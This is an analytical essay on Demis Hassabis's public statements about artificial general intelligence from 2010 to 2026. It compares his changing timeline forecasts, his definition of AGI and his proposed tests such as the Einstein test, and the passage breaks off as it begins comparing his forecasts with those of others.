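# Demis Hassabis on artificial general intelligence: how consistent his interviews were from 2010 to 2026

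## Hassabis, DeepMind and the record of his interviews

Demis Hassabis (born 1976) is a British artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and ran it until August 2026, for most of those years as a part of Google. DeepMind's goal from the start was artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hassabis says that the founders planned a 20-year project and that it is on track. He has talked about AGI in public since 2010, to journalists, podcasters, students and conference audiences, so anyone can check how consistent his views have been on when AGI will arrive, what would count as AGI, what it is for, how dangerous it is and whether companies should race to build it. Google's commercial stake in AI grew enormously over the same years, which is an obvious but not necessarily correct explanation for any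 change in his views.

### Chess, games and neuroscience

Hassabis grew up in north London, where his father ran a toy shop and his mother worked in a department store. He took up chess at four and reached master standard at about twelve. Much of what is known about his childhood comes from Hassabis himself, in *Demis Hassabis*, an interview that the American podcaster Lex Fridman published in July 2022. He says there that trying to get better at chess led him to think about where a player's ideas come from and why the brain makes mistakes. At about eight he spent his winnings from a chess competition on a ZX Spectrum, a popular British home computer, and learned to program from books. At around twelve he wrote his first AI program, which played the board game Othello using the search methods that chess programs used.

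By 16 or 17 he was designing games professionally. His biggest success was Theme Park, in which the player runs an amusement park. It sold 15 million copies, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the Economist's magazine 1843. After studying computer science at Cambridge, he started his own studio, Elixir, in 1998. Its most ambitious game, a political simulation, was released in pared-down form to lukewarm reviews, and he closed the studio in 2005. He then began a PhD in neuroscience at University College London, where he published work showing that people with amnesia also have difficulty imagining new experiences. The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010) reports that he changed fields because he wanted to build AGI and felt "it would be crazy to ignore the brain" as a blueprint.

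### DeepMind, from start-up to Google's AI division

Hassabis officially founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010 with Shane Legg, a New Zealand researcher he had met at University College London, and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend since his school days. According to Hodson, the company raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from the American investor Peter Thiel. Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million.

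In its early years, DeepMind concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward when they turn out well, and gradually learns to favour those actions. Games suited this method because a win or a score can serve as the reward. The best-known result was AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng* cites experts who considered it a decade ahead of its time. AlphaFold, which came later, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its components, and it brought Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that he also leads, split off from DeepMind in 2021 to commercialise this kind of work.

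DeepMind kept some independence from Google for nine years, and its founders negotiated for more. That period ended in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of both. Fortune (2026) traces the merger to the rise of competitors such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Hassabis gives a more practical reason in a 2026 podcast that Versolexis transcribed: Google wanted its people and computers working on one very large model, "rather than having two or three versions around the company". Both accounts can be true, since pressure from ChatGPT would explain when Google acted and the wish to pool resources would explain why it chose a merger. The merged unit, Google DeepMind, has built Google's Gemini models since then.

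Gemini and ChatGPT are both built on large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which its developers train on huge amounts of text and often on images and sound. During training, the network predicts what comes next in a passage. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. After enough repetitions, the model can answer questions, write programs and hold a conversation. Most such models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

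Pooling computers mattered because of scaling, which means improving AI with more computing power, more data and larger models of the same kind. When Patel, in *Demis Hassabis*, asked in February 2024 why Google had not simply made Gemini ten times bigger, Hassabis answered that engineers have to adjust the recipe at each new size, and that a tenfold increase is about the most they should attempt between generations. Developers can often forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but they have more trouble forecasting whether it will be better at mathematics or other skills they care about. Hassabis often contrasts scaling with a "breakthrough", by which he means a new method comparable to the transformer or AlphaGo.

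### The change of role in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app. He reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and his title is senior vice president rather than chief executive.

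*The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains the official explanation, in messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that they had long been discussing this kind of role, and that Hassabis was already spending much of his time on outside engagements.

Reporters pointed to several recent setbacks. Nolan (2026) noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the flagship model Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its June launch date and that two prominent researchers had left for competitors. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* added that several employees had publicly resigned over an April agreement letting the US military use Google's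 technology. It also cited Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription business, as saying that Hassabis cared more about long-term research than about the coding tools in which Google had fallen behind. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, announced his departure on the same day. A Google spokesperson said that the two moves were unrelated, and Google did not attribute Hassabis's move to model delays.

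Some staff saw power shift from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. In *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*, Sen (2026) reports a former employee's view that Hassabis was "known but not seen" in the part of the London office where the Gemini teams sat. Seven months earlier, the same magazine had portrayed him as a scientist-philosopher who enjoyed managing difficult geniuses.

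The evidence doesn't establish why Hassabis moved. The unflattering account relies on timing and a handful of unnamed employees, while the flattering one relies on two memos written to reassure staff. The best evidence is probably Hassabis's remark in his own memo that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while". This suggests that he had already stepped back from daily management and that the announcement made it official, as Nolan also describes it. It doesn't show whether he stepped back by choice.

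For readers of Hassabis's interviews, when he stopped running Gemini matters more than why. Until 5 August 2026 he spoke as the executive responsible for it, and he is still a senior officer of the company that sells it.

### What he said, and to whom

The earliest records are a talk and an interview from August 2010. Hassabis gave the talk, "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", on 14 August at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference on the future of AI. He argued that researchers had tried to write down the rules of thought by hand or to copy the brain's physical wiring, and he proposed to study the brain's methods and rebuild those in software. The Kurzweil Library's article, published two days earlier and based on a Skype interview, covers much of the same ground in his own words. Both are good evidence of the route he favoured before he had a product or an owner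 to defend. They are also sales pitches. Hodson reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to the conference because Thiel funded it and Hassabis wanted his money.

Newspaper and magazine profiles are the main source for 2015 and 2016, when AlphaGo made him famous. They date his remarks reliably, but a reporter picks a sentence or two out of a long conversation and often drops the question that prompted them. Hassabis turned down several requests for an interview for Hodson's article, so it relies on 25 other people, most of them anonymous. It is valuable on the company but has almost nothing new from him.

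The long podcasts keep the questions in. Fridman interviewed him in July 2022 and again in July 2025, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast of long interviews with researchers, did so in February 2024. Patel's conversation runs for 61 minutes, and a named editor, Teddy Kim, tidied the transcript, so it reads smoothly and is a poor guide to where Hassabis hesitated. The 2025 conversation lasts about two and a half hours. Fridman, in *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, warns that people typed the text and that it may contain errors. The timed outline on the episode page, by Fridman, in *Demis Hassabis*, shows how the time went: almost eleven minutes on the path to AGI, a little over three on scaling laws, and not quite five on p(doom), the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. (Times in the outline run about six and a half minutes ahead of those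 in the transcript, apparently because the outline counts the advertisements.)

The 2022 conversation needs the most care because the transcript on AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's website has no speaker names and many errors. It gives the host's name as "Lux Readman" and replaces chess "boards" with "balls". It also describes Hassabis, at twelve, as the second highest rated chess player in the world, omitting the qualifier "for his age", which Hodson includes.

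Interviews multiply in 2026, and their quality varies more:

- In January Arjun Kharpal and Steve Kovach of the broadcaster CNBC questioned him in London for 53 minutes, according to Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), a page on a site that summarises podcasts.
- The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed him before an audience at Davos in the same month. Stellar Moments gives the length as 34 minutes, and Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, printed the conversation.
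- The journal Daedalus carried a printed dialogue, by Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*. James Manyika is himself a senior executive at Google, so this is a talk between colleagues.
- Jonathan Levin, the president of Stanford University, spoke with him at the university's business school. The account by McDowell (2026) is an article with quotations.
- The Wall Street Journal interviewed him in October, and other outlets spread his new forecast, among them Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Reports at second hand pick up mistakes. The Chinese one, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), still calls him chief executive of Google DeepMind, eleven weeks after he gave up the title. It also has his answers in Chinese, which makes it useless for his exact wording.

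Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026) draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Its account of the early years therefore relies heavily on memory. Google's podcast and the films made with the company's cooperation raise separate problems.

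Friendly interviewers conducted most of the long conversations. Fridman and Patel both open by calling it an honour to speak with Hassabis. They are knowledgeable and get detailed technical answers, but friendly hosts seldom read a guest his old statements and ask him to reconcile them, so someone else has to make the comparison.

### Comparing one year with another

The Guardian's profile of February 2016 gives two versions of Hassabis's forecast. The reporter writes that AGI is "many decades off", while Hassabis is quoted as saying that it is "still decades away". "Decades" means at least twenty years, so the implied date (the date of the forecast plus the time it predicts) is 2036 or later. "Many decades" suggests the middle of the century or beyond. Attributing the reporter's phrase to Hassabis makes him seem more sceptical in 2016 than his own words do, and makes every later forecast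 look like a sharper change. The reporter may have been paraphrasing something Hassabis said, but readers can't tell, so it is safer to count only the quoted words as his.

What Hassabis said in a given year is the best evidence of what he thought that year, and his later recollections of his earlier beliefs need some backing from the time. He told Patel in 2024 that in 2010 "no one was thinking about AI let alone AGI", yet the Kurzweil Library's article from August 2010 contrasts his talk with "the other talks on AGI" at the same conference. He was no doubt exaggerating to make a fair point about how small the field was, but a historian who had only the 2024 remark would get 2010 wrong. Other recollections are better supported. At Stanford in 2026 he recalled pitching DeepMind to investors with a two-step plan, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Hodson wrote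 in 2019 that this had been the company's mission since its founding, which supports the recollection but doesn't prove it, since Hodson was writing nine years after the event.

Hassabis's answer sometimes changes because the question is different. In the 2010 interview, he says that researchers are "at least 50 years away" from reaching AGI by emulating a whole brain in a machine, which would mean 2060 at the earliest. He was arguing against that approach, and the article gives no date for his own. The estimate therefore doesn't show that he changed his mind, although it differs sharply from almost everything he has said since.

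## When AGI would arrive: from a 20-year roadmap to 2030

In 2016 Hassabis said that human-level AI was decades away. By October 2026 he expected AGI within two or three years. He also says that DeepMind began in 2010 as a 20-year project and is on track, which would mean AGI in 2030. In 2016 that was 14 years away, which is an odd length of time to call "decades", so either the early forecast or the claim about the plan must be less precise than it sounds.

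### The dated forecasts

At the end of a public lecture on AI at Oxford on 24 February 2016, Hassabis (2016) turned to ethics and said that the debate about how to use AI should start now, even though human-level AI was "decades away". The machine-made transcript garbles the words just before that phrase, but the sentence only makes sense if he meant that human-level AI was a long way off.

Hassabis said "decades" that evening despite having good reasons for optimism. AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion Fan Hui by five games to nil the previous October, when the team had hoped to win at least one. He told the audience that many experts had expected such a result to come about ten years later.

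He was vaguer over the next few years. *Probably the smartest brain in Britain* (Whipple, 2018), an interview in The Times Magazine that December, reported his view that AI could learn to work like a scientist "in the medium term" and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. In July 2022 he discussed with Fridman how to test for AGI, how far large models would go and what he would ask the first such system, but he gave no dates. He was more specific about biology, where he hoped for a virtual cell, a computer simulation of a living cell, "maybe in the next 10 years".

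Hassabis gave a much shorter forecast at a Wall Street Journal conference on 2 May 2023, saying that human-level AI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" (Bove, 2023). He was extrapolating from recent progress, which he called "pretty incredible" and saw no reason to expect to slow down. The headline of Bove's article, *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, omits the decade, which makes the forecast look bolder than it was.

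When Patel asked for his timeline in February 2024, Hassabis declined to give specific numbers because there were too many unknowns, but said he wouldn't be surprised by "AGI-like systems within the next decade". In January 2025, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he first said "a handful of years". When Kantrowitz suggested a couple, Hassabis corrected it to three to five. That July he told Fridman there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

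The October 2026 forecast comes from other outlets' reports of Hassabis's Wall Street Journal interview. He expects AGI within three years according to Kanchwala's headline, and in two to three years according to the Chinese report.

| When said | His words | Implied date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | "decades away" | 2016 + at least 20 = 2036 or later | Hassabis, Oxford lecture |
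| May 2023 | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | 2023 + up to 10 = by 2033 | Bove |
| February 2024 | "AGI-like systems within the next decade" | 2024 + up to 10 = by 2034 | Patel |
| January 2025 | "probably three to five years away" | 2025 + 3 to 5 = 2028 to 2030 | Kantrowitz |
| July 2025 | 50% by 2030 (paraphrase) | 2030, as an even chance | Fridman |
| October 2026 | two to three years (paraphrase) | 2026 + 2 to 3 = 2028 to 2029 | Kanchwala and the Chinese report |

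The table leaves out his WIRED interviews of 2015 and 2025 and some of his remarks from 2026. The 2015 interview is the most important omission. It is early enough to be evidence about a 20-year plan, so any conclusion about that plan is provisional without it.

### How far the forecast moved

Only the July 2025 forecast includes a numerical probability. The 2023 and 2024 forecasts commit Hassabis to very little, because "could be" and "wouldn't be surprised" fit a 20% chance as well as an 80% one. The "probably" of January 2025 commits him to more. Taken literally, it means he thought AGI more likely than not by early 2030, which is close to the even chance he gave six months later. The 2016 remark is the least hedged, with no "maybe" or "probably", but it was an aside in a passage about ethics, and he may not have weighed the words as a forecast.

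The statements also differ in what they predict. In 2024 he forecast "AGI-like" systems, which might not meet his full definition of AGI. AGI itself could therefore arrive after 2034 without contradicting that forecast.

Even with these allowances, Hassabis's forecast moved at least six years earlier between the Oxford lecture and the January 2025 interview, and more if "decades" meant three or four. The two were almost nine years apart, so if he had kept the same date in mind, a wait of at least 20 years would have shrunk to at least 11. Instead, it shrank to five at most.

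Most of the change had happened by May 2023, when Hassabis's forecast of 2033 or earlier no longer overlapped with his earlier forecast of 2036 or later. Over the next nine months his forecast hardly changed. "Within a decade" became "within the next decade", and the latest implied date moved to 2034 only because he was now speaking in 2024. The change by January 2025 looks large, since the latest date fell from 2034 to 2030, but part of it may be due to Kantrowitz asking a follow-up question.

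Hassabis's October 2026 forecast of AGI in "two to three years" is close to his January 2025 forecast of "three to five years". Counted from when he made them, the earlier forecast covers January 2028 to January 2030, and the newer one covers October 2028 to October 2029. The newer range is narrower, and its midpoint is three months later, in April 2029 rather than January 2029. The Chinese report describes the change as AGI coming sooner, which would be right only if he had repeated "three to five years" more recently. If he had said it in January 2026, for example, the midpoint would have moved nine months earlier.

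His tone became more urgent in 2026. He wrote in his August memo that AGI felt close, and Kanchwala's headline quotes him as saying "It's soon". His tone could become more urgent without a change in his forecast, because if he expected AGI in 2029, it would be closer in 2026 than in 2024.

### Was it always a 20-year project?

Hassabis told Patel in February 2024 that DeepMind's founders "thought of it as a 20-year project" when they started in 2010, and that he believed they were on track. He found this "kind of amazing", because the usual joke about 20-year projects is that they are always 20 years away. Twenty years from the official founding in November 2010 is November 2030.

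The goal itself is well documented. Hassabis's August 2010 talk had "Building AGI" in its title. In 2016, three years before Hodson's article, he presented to an Oxford audience the two-step mission of solving intelligence and then everything else. This gives his later recollections of the mission firmer support.

The schedule is harder to confirm. The Kurzweil Library's article of August 2010 gives no date for Hassabis's own route to AGI. In a 2022 interview with Fridman, he recalled the two steps of his early pitch and "the kind of looks we got", but mentioned no number of years. An early pitch may well have contained a timetable, since he was courting Peter Thiel in 2010 and an investor would presumably have asked how long it would take.

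In a short essay in *General Purpose Learning Machines*, the three founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), wrote that they had argued for years that AI was progressing rapidly and would make "a whole lot more progress". That optimism is compatible with expecting AGI in either 2030 or 2060.

One reason to want better evidence than his memory is that he seems to use "20 years" as a round number. In the same conversation with Patel, he said that he and Shane Legg "were already thinking 20 years ago" about AGI's consequences, before they started DeepMind. Twenty years before that interview was 2004, when Hassabis was still running his games studio and had not yet met Legg at University College London. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz that "we've been working on this for more than 20 years". If the project's 20 years were counted from the start of that work, they would already have ended.

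The second is that he tends to remember his career as more orderly than it probably was. He told Whipple that from his teens "it was a pretty coordinated plan" and that he always had a company like DeepMind in mind. In his account, he ran a games studio to learn how to manage a company, and closed it once he had learnt enough. This leaves out the lukewarm reception of the studio's most ambitious game. He may well have wanted to build AI since he was 16 and still have closed the studio because it was struggling. But this tendency is a reason for caution about a schedule that he describes 14 years later, when the date happens to look achievable.

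### A fixed target, a moving forecast or a private plan

If Hassabis had a fixed target of 2030 from the beginning, his statements since 2023 fit it fairly well. The year 2030 falls inside the ranges he gave in 2023 and 2024, at the edge of the one from January 2025 and just after the one from October 2026. This is weaker support than it seems, because "within a decade" in 2023 would have fitted 2026 or 2033 equally well. The 2016 statement doesn't fit at all. And "on track" has to carry a modest meaning, since in July 2025 he gave AGI only an even chance of arriving by 2030. (For a project this ambitious, an even chance of meeting the original deadline would still be remarkable.)

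A second possibility is that in 2016 he did think AGI was decades away, and changed his mind as the technology improved. There is good evidence for this, some of it from Hassabis. He told Patel that today's large models were "almost unreasonably effective" and that how far scaling had gone surprised almost everyone. Five or more years earlier, he said, he would have thought that another algorithmic breakthrough might be necessary before such systems could form concepts and abstractions. This is also a later recollection, but it doesn't flatter him, and his remarks at the time support it. At Oxford he had said that deep learning was not "the whole story" and that full intelligence would also need reinforcement learning, memory and other advances. If he expected AGI to need several inventions, and one method then achieved some of what he thought would require the others, he had reason to bring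 his date forward.

The third possibility is that the founders privately aimed for 2030 while Hassabis spoke more cautiously in public. He certainly had reasons to. He told Fridman that in the early days they stopped mentioning their mission to their professors, who would have rolled their eyes and thought it career suicide. By 2016 he was asking for a calm debate about ethics, and a short forecast would have alarmed people. But he spoke boldly about other things. In the Oxford lecture he compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme and proposed to solve everything else once he had solved intelligence, so it would be strange if he hid only the date. The theory is also hard to disprove, because any cautious statement he made could be dismissed as insincere. A business plan, investor presentation or email from 2010 to 2014 with a date in it would be evidence for it.

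The second explanation for his forecasts seems the most likely, and it is compatible with a limited kind of 20-year plan. Founders can organise a company around a 20-year effort, choosing research that might succeed in that time, while thinking that it will probably take longer. Hassabis came close to describing this when he told Fridman that "we plan for success", however remote success had looked in 2010. On this view, he meant what he said in 2016 and his 2024 recollection is roughly true, but he didn't foresee the date.

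His defenders can fairly reply that a good forecaster changes a forecast in response to evidence. A researcher who said "decades" in 2016 and still said it in 2025, despite the progress of language models, would have been consistent but probably wrong. This reply is harder to reconcile with the claim that the project was always on schedule, because the more the progress of the last few years surprised him, the more luck was involved in keeping to a timetable from 2010. Unexpected delays and advances may have cancelled out, and he did tell Patel that the founders "couldn't have predicted every twist and turn" but had the general direction right. Still, in that interview he acknowledged changing his mind about methods and did not mention changing it about dates. His forecasts are defensible, but it is fair to criticize how he describes his record.

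### Did Google's interests shorten the forecast?

The timing of the 2023 forecast gives reason for suspicion because, as a head of AI products, Hassabis stood to gain from telling a business audience that the technology would soon become far more powerful. Google had put him in charge of its merged AI division only the month before. According to Bove, he also said at the conference that DeepMind's current priority was to build AI into more products, and compared the effects to those of the first iPhone.

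But the same months brought much new evidence about what language models could do, so the date of the forecast can't show which of the two influenced him. Google already owned DeepMind in 2016, when he said "decades", although it had much less at stake in AI then. In January 2025, with Gemini on the market, he told Kantrowitz that today's systems were "still pretty far away" from the inventiveness he expected of AGI. Kantrowitz also reports that Hassabis expected no lab to reach AGI that year and criticised people who hype the technology for business reasons. This counts somewhat against the commercial explanation, though playing down claims of imminent AGI also suits a company when its rivals are making most of them.

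In July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, Hassabis told Fridman that AI had made "three or four" huge leaps since 2010 and that "maybe there's a few more still needed". That is about one leap every three to four years. At that pace, three more would take nine to twelve years and end between 2031 and 2034, close to the "within a decade" that he offered the following May. Hassabis did not do this calculation himself, and leaps may not arrive at regular intervals, but it suggests that he had already moved away from "decades" before ChatGPT turned AGI into a commercial race for Google.

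## What a system must do before he would call it AGI

Hassabis seems, for the most part, to have raised his standard for AGI. Since 2015 he has said it must be able to learn anything a person can, and by 2026 he also said it must be able to match Einstein and Mozart. An earlier predicted date for AGI would mean little if he had lowered that standard.

### From a general learner to the whole human mind

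*Will smart machines out-create us?* (Bell, 2015) reports that Hassabis, in a lecture at the British Museum in November 2015, described AGI as "a general learning system" and said it was "many decades away". He contrasted it with narrow AI, which engineers build for one task, such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nothing in Deep Blue's code would have helped it play noughts and crosses, whereas Kasparov could also speak several languages and drive a car. A general system would therefore have to learn for itself and apply what it learned in one domain to another. In the same period, Hassabis also described AI as a process that turns unstructured information into usable knowledge. That description is too broad to set a particular standard, since it also fits a spam filter.

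His view of how broad AGI must be has hardly changed in eleven years. He told the Deep Blue story again to Fridman in July 2022 and at Stanford in May 2026, where McDowell recorded it, and drew the same lesson each time. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that the "general" in AGI means general learning, the ability to acquire new knowledge in any domain.

It is less clear how capable he thought such a system had to be. In July 2025 he told Fridman that his definition was "quite a high bar and always has been", because the system must match the cognitive functions of the brain, and it must do so consistently. Hassabis said that current systems have "jagged intelligence", meaning they are very good at some things and badly flawed at others. In his dialogue with Manyika, he said that a model that solves Mathematical Olympiad problems can fail at elementary mathematics when someone words the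 question slightly differently, which a human mathematician would not do.

Hassabis gave his most demanding definition to Kantrowitz in January 2026. He said AGI must have "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all", including the ability to produce a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. He then added physical intelligence, the control that elite athletes have over their bodies.

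The 2015 lecture gives some reason to doubt that the bar was always this high. Hassabis told his audience, many of whom worked in television, that he didn't expect computers to direct films as well as Ridley Scott for a long time, "if ever". He expressed no such doubt about AGI, which he was trying to build. These positions are hard to reconcile if AGI already had to do everything the best artists can do. He may have had a lower bar in mind, or he may have been reassuring people about their jobs.

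A later interview, *Demis Hassabis, DeepMind and AI*, appears in *Game Changer*, a book about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. Hassabis says the best scientists "know the right question to ask", but he is talking about people, so it is unclear whether he would require the same of AGI. He describes general AI as a multiplier for human ingenuity, which could mean a very good assistant.

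In July 2022 he told Fridman that a machine would have "a true intelligence" if it could match or exceed human cognitive capabilities, including actions and creativity. ChatGPT came out four months later, so he did not invent this standard in response to it. His "always" is right about breadth. On creativity, it has good support from 2022 but is unproven for earlier years.

Kantrowitz objected that a system able to do all this would be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because Einstein and Feynman came up with new theories using ordinary human brains. He reserves "superintelligence" for things no brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. No single person has been Einstein, Mozart and an Olympic athlete, so a system that met his definition of AGI would surpass every individual who has ever lived. Hassabis, however, compares the system with what human brains have done across all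 of history. That standard is coherent, but it is much higher than what most listeners would understand by the "human-level AI" of his early forecasts.

The definition also suits Google. It lets Hassabis dismiss competitors who say that AGI has arrived, and he told Kantrowitz that AGI shouldn't become "a marketing term for commercial gain". In June 2026 he told the news site Semafor that a model improving itself through text and code alone would not reach AGI, because AGI must understand the physical world. AI科技大本营's *“现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026) gives Anthropic's Mythos as his example of such a model, and notes that he was speaking in the week when Google's shares fell almost 7% after two prominent researchers left. The physical-world requirement is convenient for Google, which makes video models and works on robotics. But he had already told Fridman in 2022 that language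 was not the only ability that mattered, so Google's interests probably affect how often he makes the point more than whether he believes it.

Hassabis's requirements for AGI stayed the same or became stricter, so they can't explain why his forecasts became shorter, with one possible exception. In January 2026, he included athletic ability and put AGI five to ten years away. In October he said two to three years, and the definition that Kanchwala reports covers only cognitive abilities. Dropping athletic ability may explain some of the difference, but he may still require it and a short news report may have omitted it.

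### How he would test for it

In the Turing test, a judge converses with a hidden machine and tries to tell it from a person. Hassabis doesn't think much of it as a formal test. He told Fridman in 2022 that Turing's 1950 paper doesn't specify what the judge should know or how long the conversation should last. He recalled that someone had already claimed that a simple program passed the test, after having it pretend to be a child.

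His first replacement, proposed in 2022, was to check for human-level performance on "thousands, perhaps even millions" of tasks, enough to cover everything the mind does. In July 2025 he spoke of tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that humans can do. Such a test would expose many gaps, but developers can train a model for any test whose contents they can predict. Hassabis seems to agree. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an account of his October interview with the Wall Street Journal, reports that he regards high scores on popular science, mathematics and programming benchmarks as narrow optimisation.

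In the second test, a few hundred of the world's leading experts would have a month or two to find an obvious flaw in the system. He wanted "the Terence Taos of each subject area", a reference to the mathematician. If they found nothing, he would be fairly confident that the system was fully general. Experts can follow up on a suspicious answer, so this test is harder to prepare for than a fixed list of tasks.

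Fridman objected that humans have obvious flaws too, and that experts would soon take the system's strengths for granted and fixate on its weaknesses. Hassabis didn't define an obvious flaw, but his examples suggest he meant a mistake that a competent person in the field wouldn't make. By that standard, the models he discussed with Manyika would have failed even without expert testers, because he said an average person could easily find things they couldn't do, such as play chess at amateur level.

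The other two tests look for invention. The better known is now called the Einstein test:

1. Collect what people had written up to a certain year.
2. Train a model on that material and nothing later.
3. See whether it can discover relativity, as Einstein did.

Hassabis has described this test with several cut-off years. According to Zaruko's *The Einstein Test*, he used 1911 in an interview in Bangalore on 17 February 2026. Aperture, a site with notes on his interviews, quotes him using 1901 when he spoke to Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups.

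| When | Cut-off | What the model must find | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1900 | special and general relativity | Fridman |
| Early 2026 | 1910 | general relativity | Hassabis and Manyika |
| February 2026 | 1911 | general relativity | Zaruko |
| 2026 | 1901 | Einstein's work of 1905, including special relativity | Aperture |

The differences matter because they change how much the model would have to discover. Einstein published special relativity, his theory of space, time and motion, in 1905. He completed general relativity, which extends it to gravity, in 1915. A model with a 1900 cut-off would have to find both. A model with a 1911 cut-off would still have to do something extraordinary to reach general relativity, but its training data could include special relativity and Einstein's 1907 argument that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which was his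 starting point for the general theory.

程 dates the test to February 2026 and gives it the 1901 cut-off, which seems to merge two versions. Hassabis had already raised the idea in January 2025, when he asked whether a system could have come up with relativity using only the information Einstein had.

The test would be hard to run properly. Far less text survives from before 1900 than developers use to train a modern model, so the model might fail for lack of data rather than lack of creativity. A pass would be suspect if the training data included later notes or editions, or if the researchers, who know the answer, had steered the model towards it with their questions.

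The last test is to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. It came out of a distinction Hassabis drew for Fridman in 2022 between interpolation, extrapolation and true invention. A system interpolates when it averages its examples, such as by drawing a typical cat after seeing millions of cats. Extrapolation goes beyond the examples, and he credited AlphaGo with this for move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, which a human would have been unlikely to play. He said true invention would be creating Go itself.

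He specified that the game should take five minutes to learn and more than a lifetime to master, be beautiful, and last three or four hours. He thought AI systems of the time couldn't work from such abstract goals, and in July 2025 he still thought AI systems wouldn't know how to turn those goals into a manageable problem. Judging the result would also be hard. Fridman suggested having an AI learn the new game from scratch and timing how long it kept improving, which would measure depth but not beauty.

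Hassabis told Manyika that several clear cases of invention would only make a system a candidate for AGI, and that an exhaustive search for flaws should follow. It makes sense to require both, because a system could invent something remarkable and still fail at arithmetic, or do everything else competently and never invent anything.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In January 2026 Hassabis told Kantrowitz that current systems were "nowhere near" the creativity he meant, no matter how many Erdős problems they solved. (Paul Erdős was a mathematician who left hundreds of open questions.) In Bangalore the next month, he said they clearly couldn't pass the Einstein test.

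AI then solved much harder problems than he probably had in mind. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture held that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. In November, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution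 of prime numbers.

In all three results, the AI found something new and surprising while answering a question that humans had asked. In Hassabis's terms, this looks more like move 37 than like the invention of Go. The results are also weak evidence about jaggedness, since a model can prove a famous theorem and still make mistakes that no mathematician would. So they don't amount to AGI by his stated tests.

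That answer is consistent with the standard he had already set. In 2022 he asked for a system that could invent Go, and in January 2025 he told Kantrowitz that he wanted systems to propose scientific conjectures, not just prove existing ones. At Stanford in May 2026 he said that there were "more levels of creativity" than AlphaGo had shown. According to 程, he still considered original thought the most important mark of AGI in October, after the first two of the three results.

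His claim that asking the question is harder than answering it is more doubtful. He told Manyika that it would be "much more difficult" for AI to come up with a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis than to solve a difficult problem. Yet Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in a short paper in 1859, and mathematicians have failed to prove it in the more than 160 years since. Stating a conjecture can be easy, but few conjectures turn out to matter, and other people may need decades to find out which ones do.

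A system could meet Hassabis's standard for invention well before anyone could show that it had. He wants a new conjecture that mathematicians agree is "super meaningful", and they may not agree for years. By contrast, they can check a proof soon after an AI produces it, and a computer can sometimes do it for them.

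## How his dates compare with Shane Legg's, DeepMind's papers and outside forecasts

Hassabis's expected date for AGI moved at least six years earlier between 2016 and 2025. Whether that counts as steady depends partly on how far other people's dates moved over the same years. One way to compare them is to calculate each forecaster's drift:

drift = (later implied date − earlier implied date) ÷ years between the forecasts

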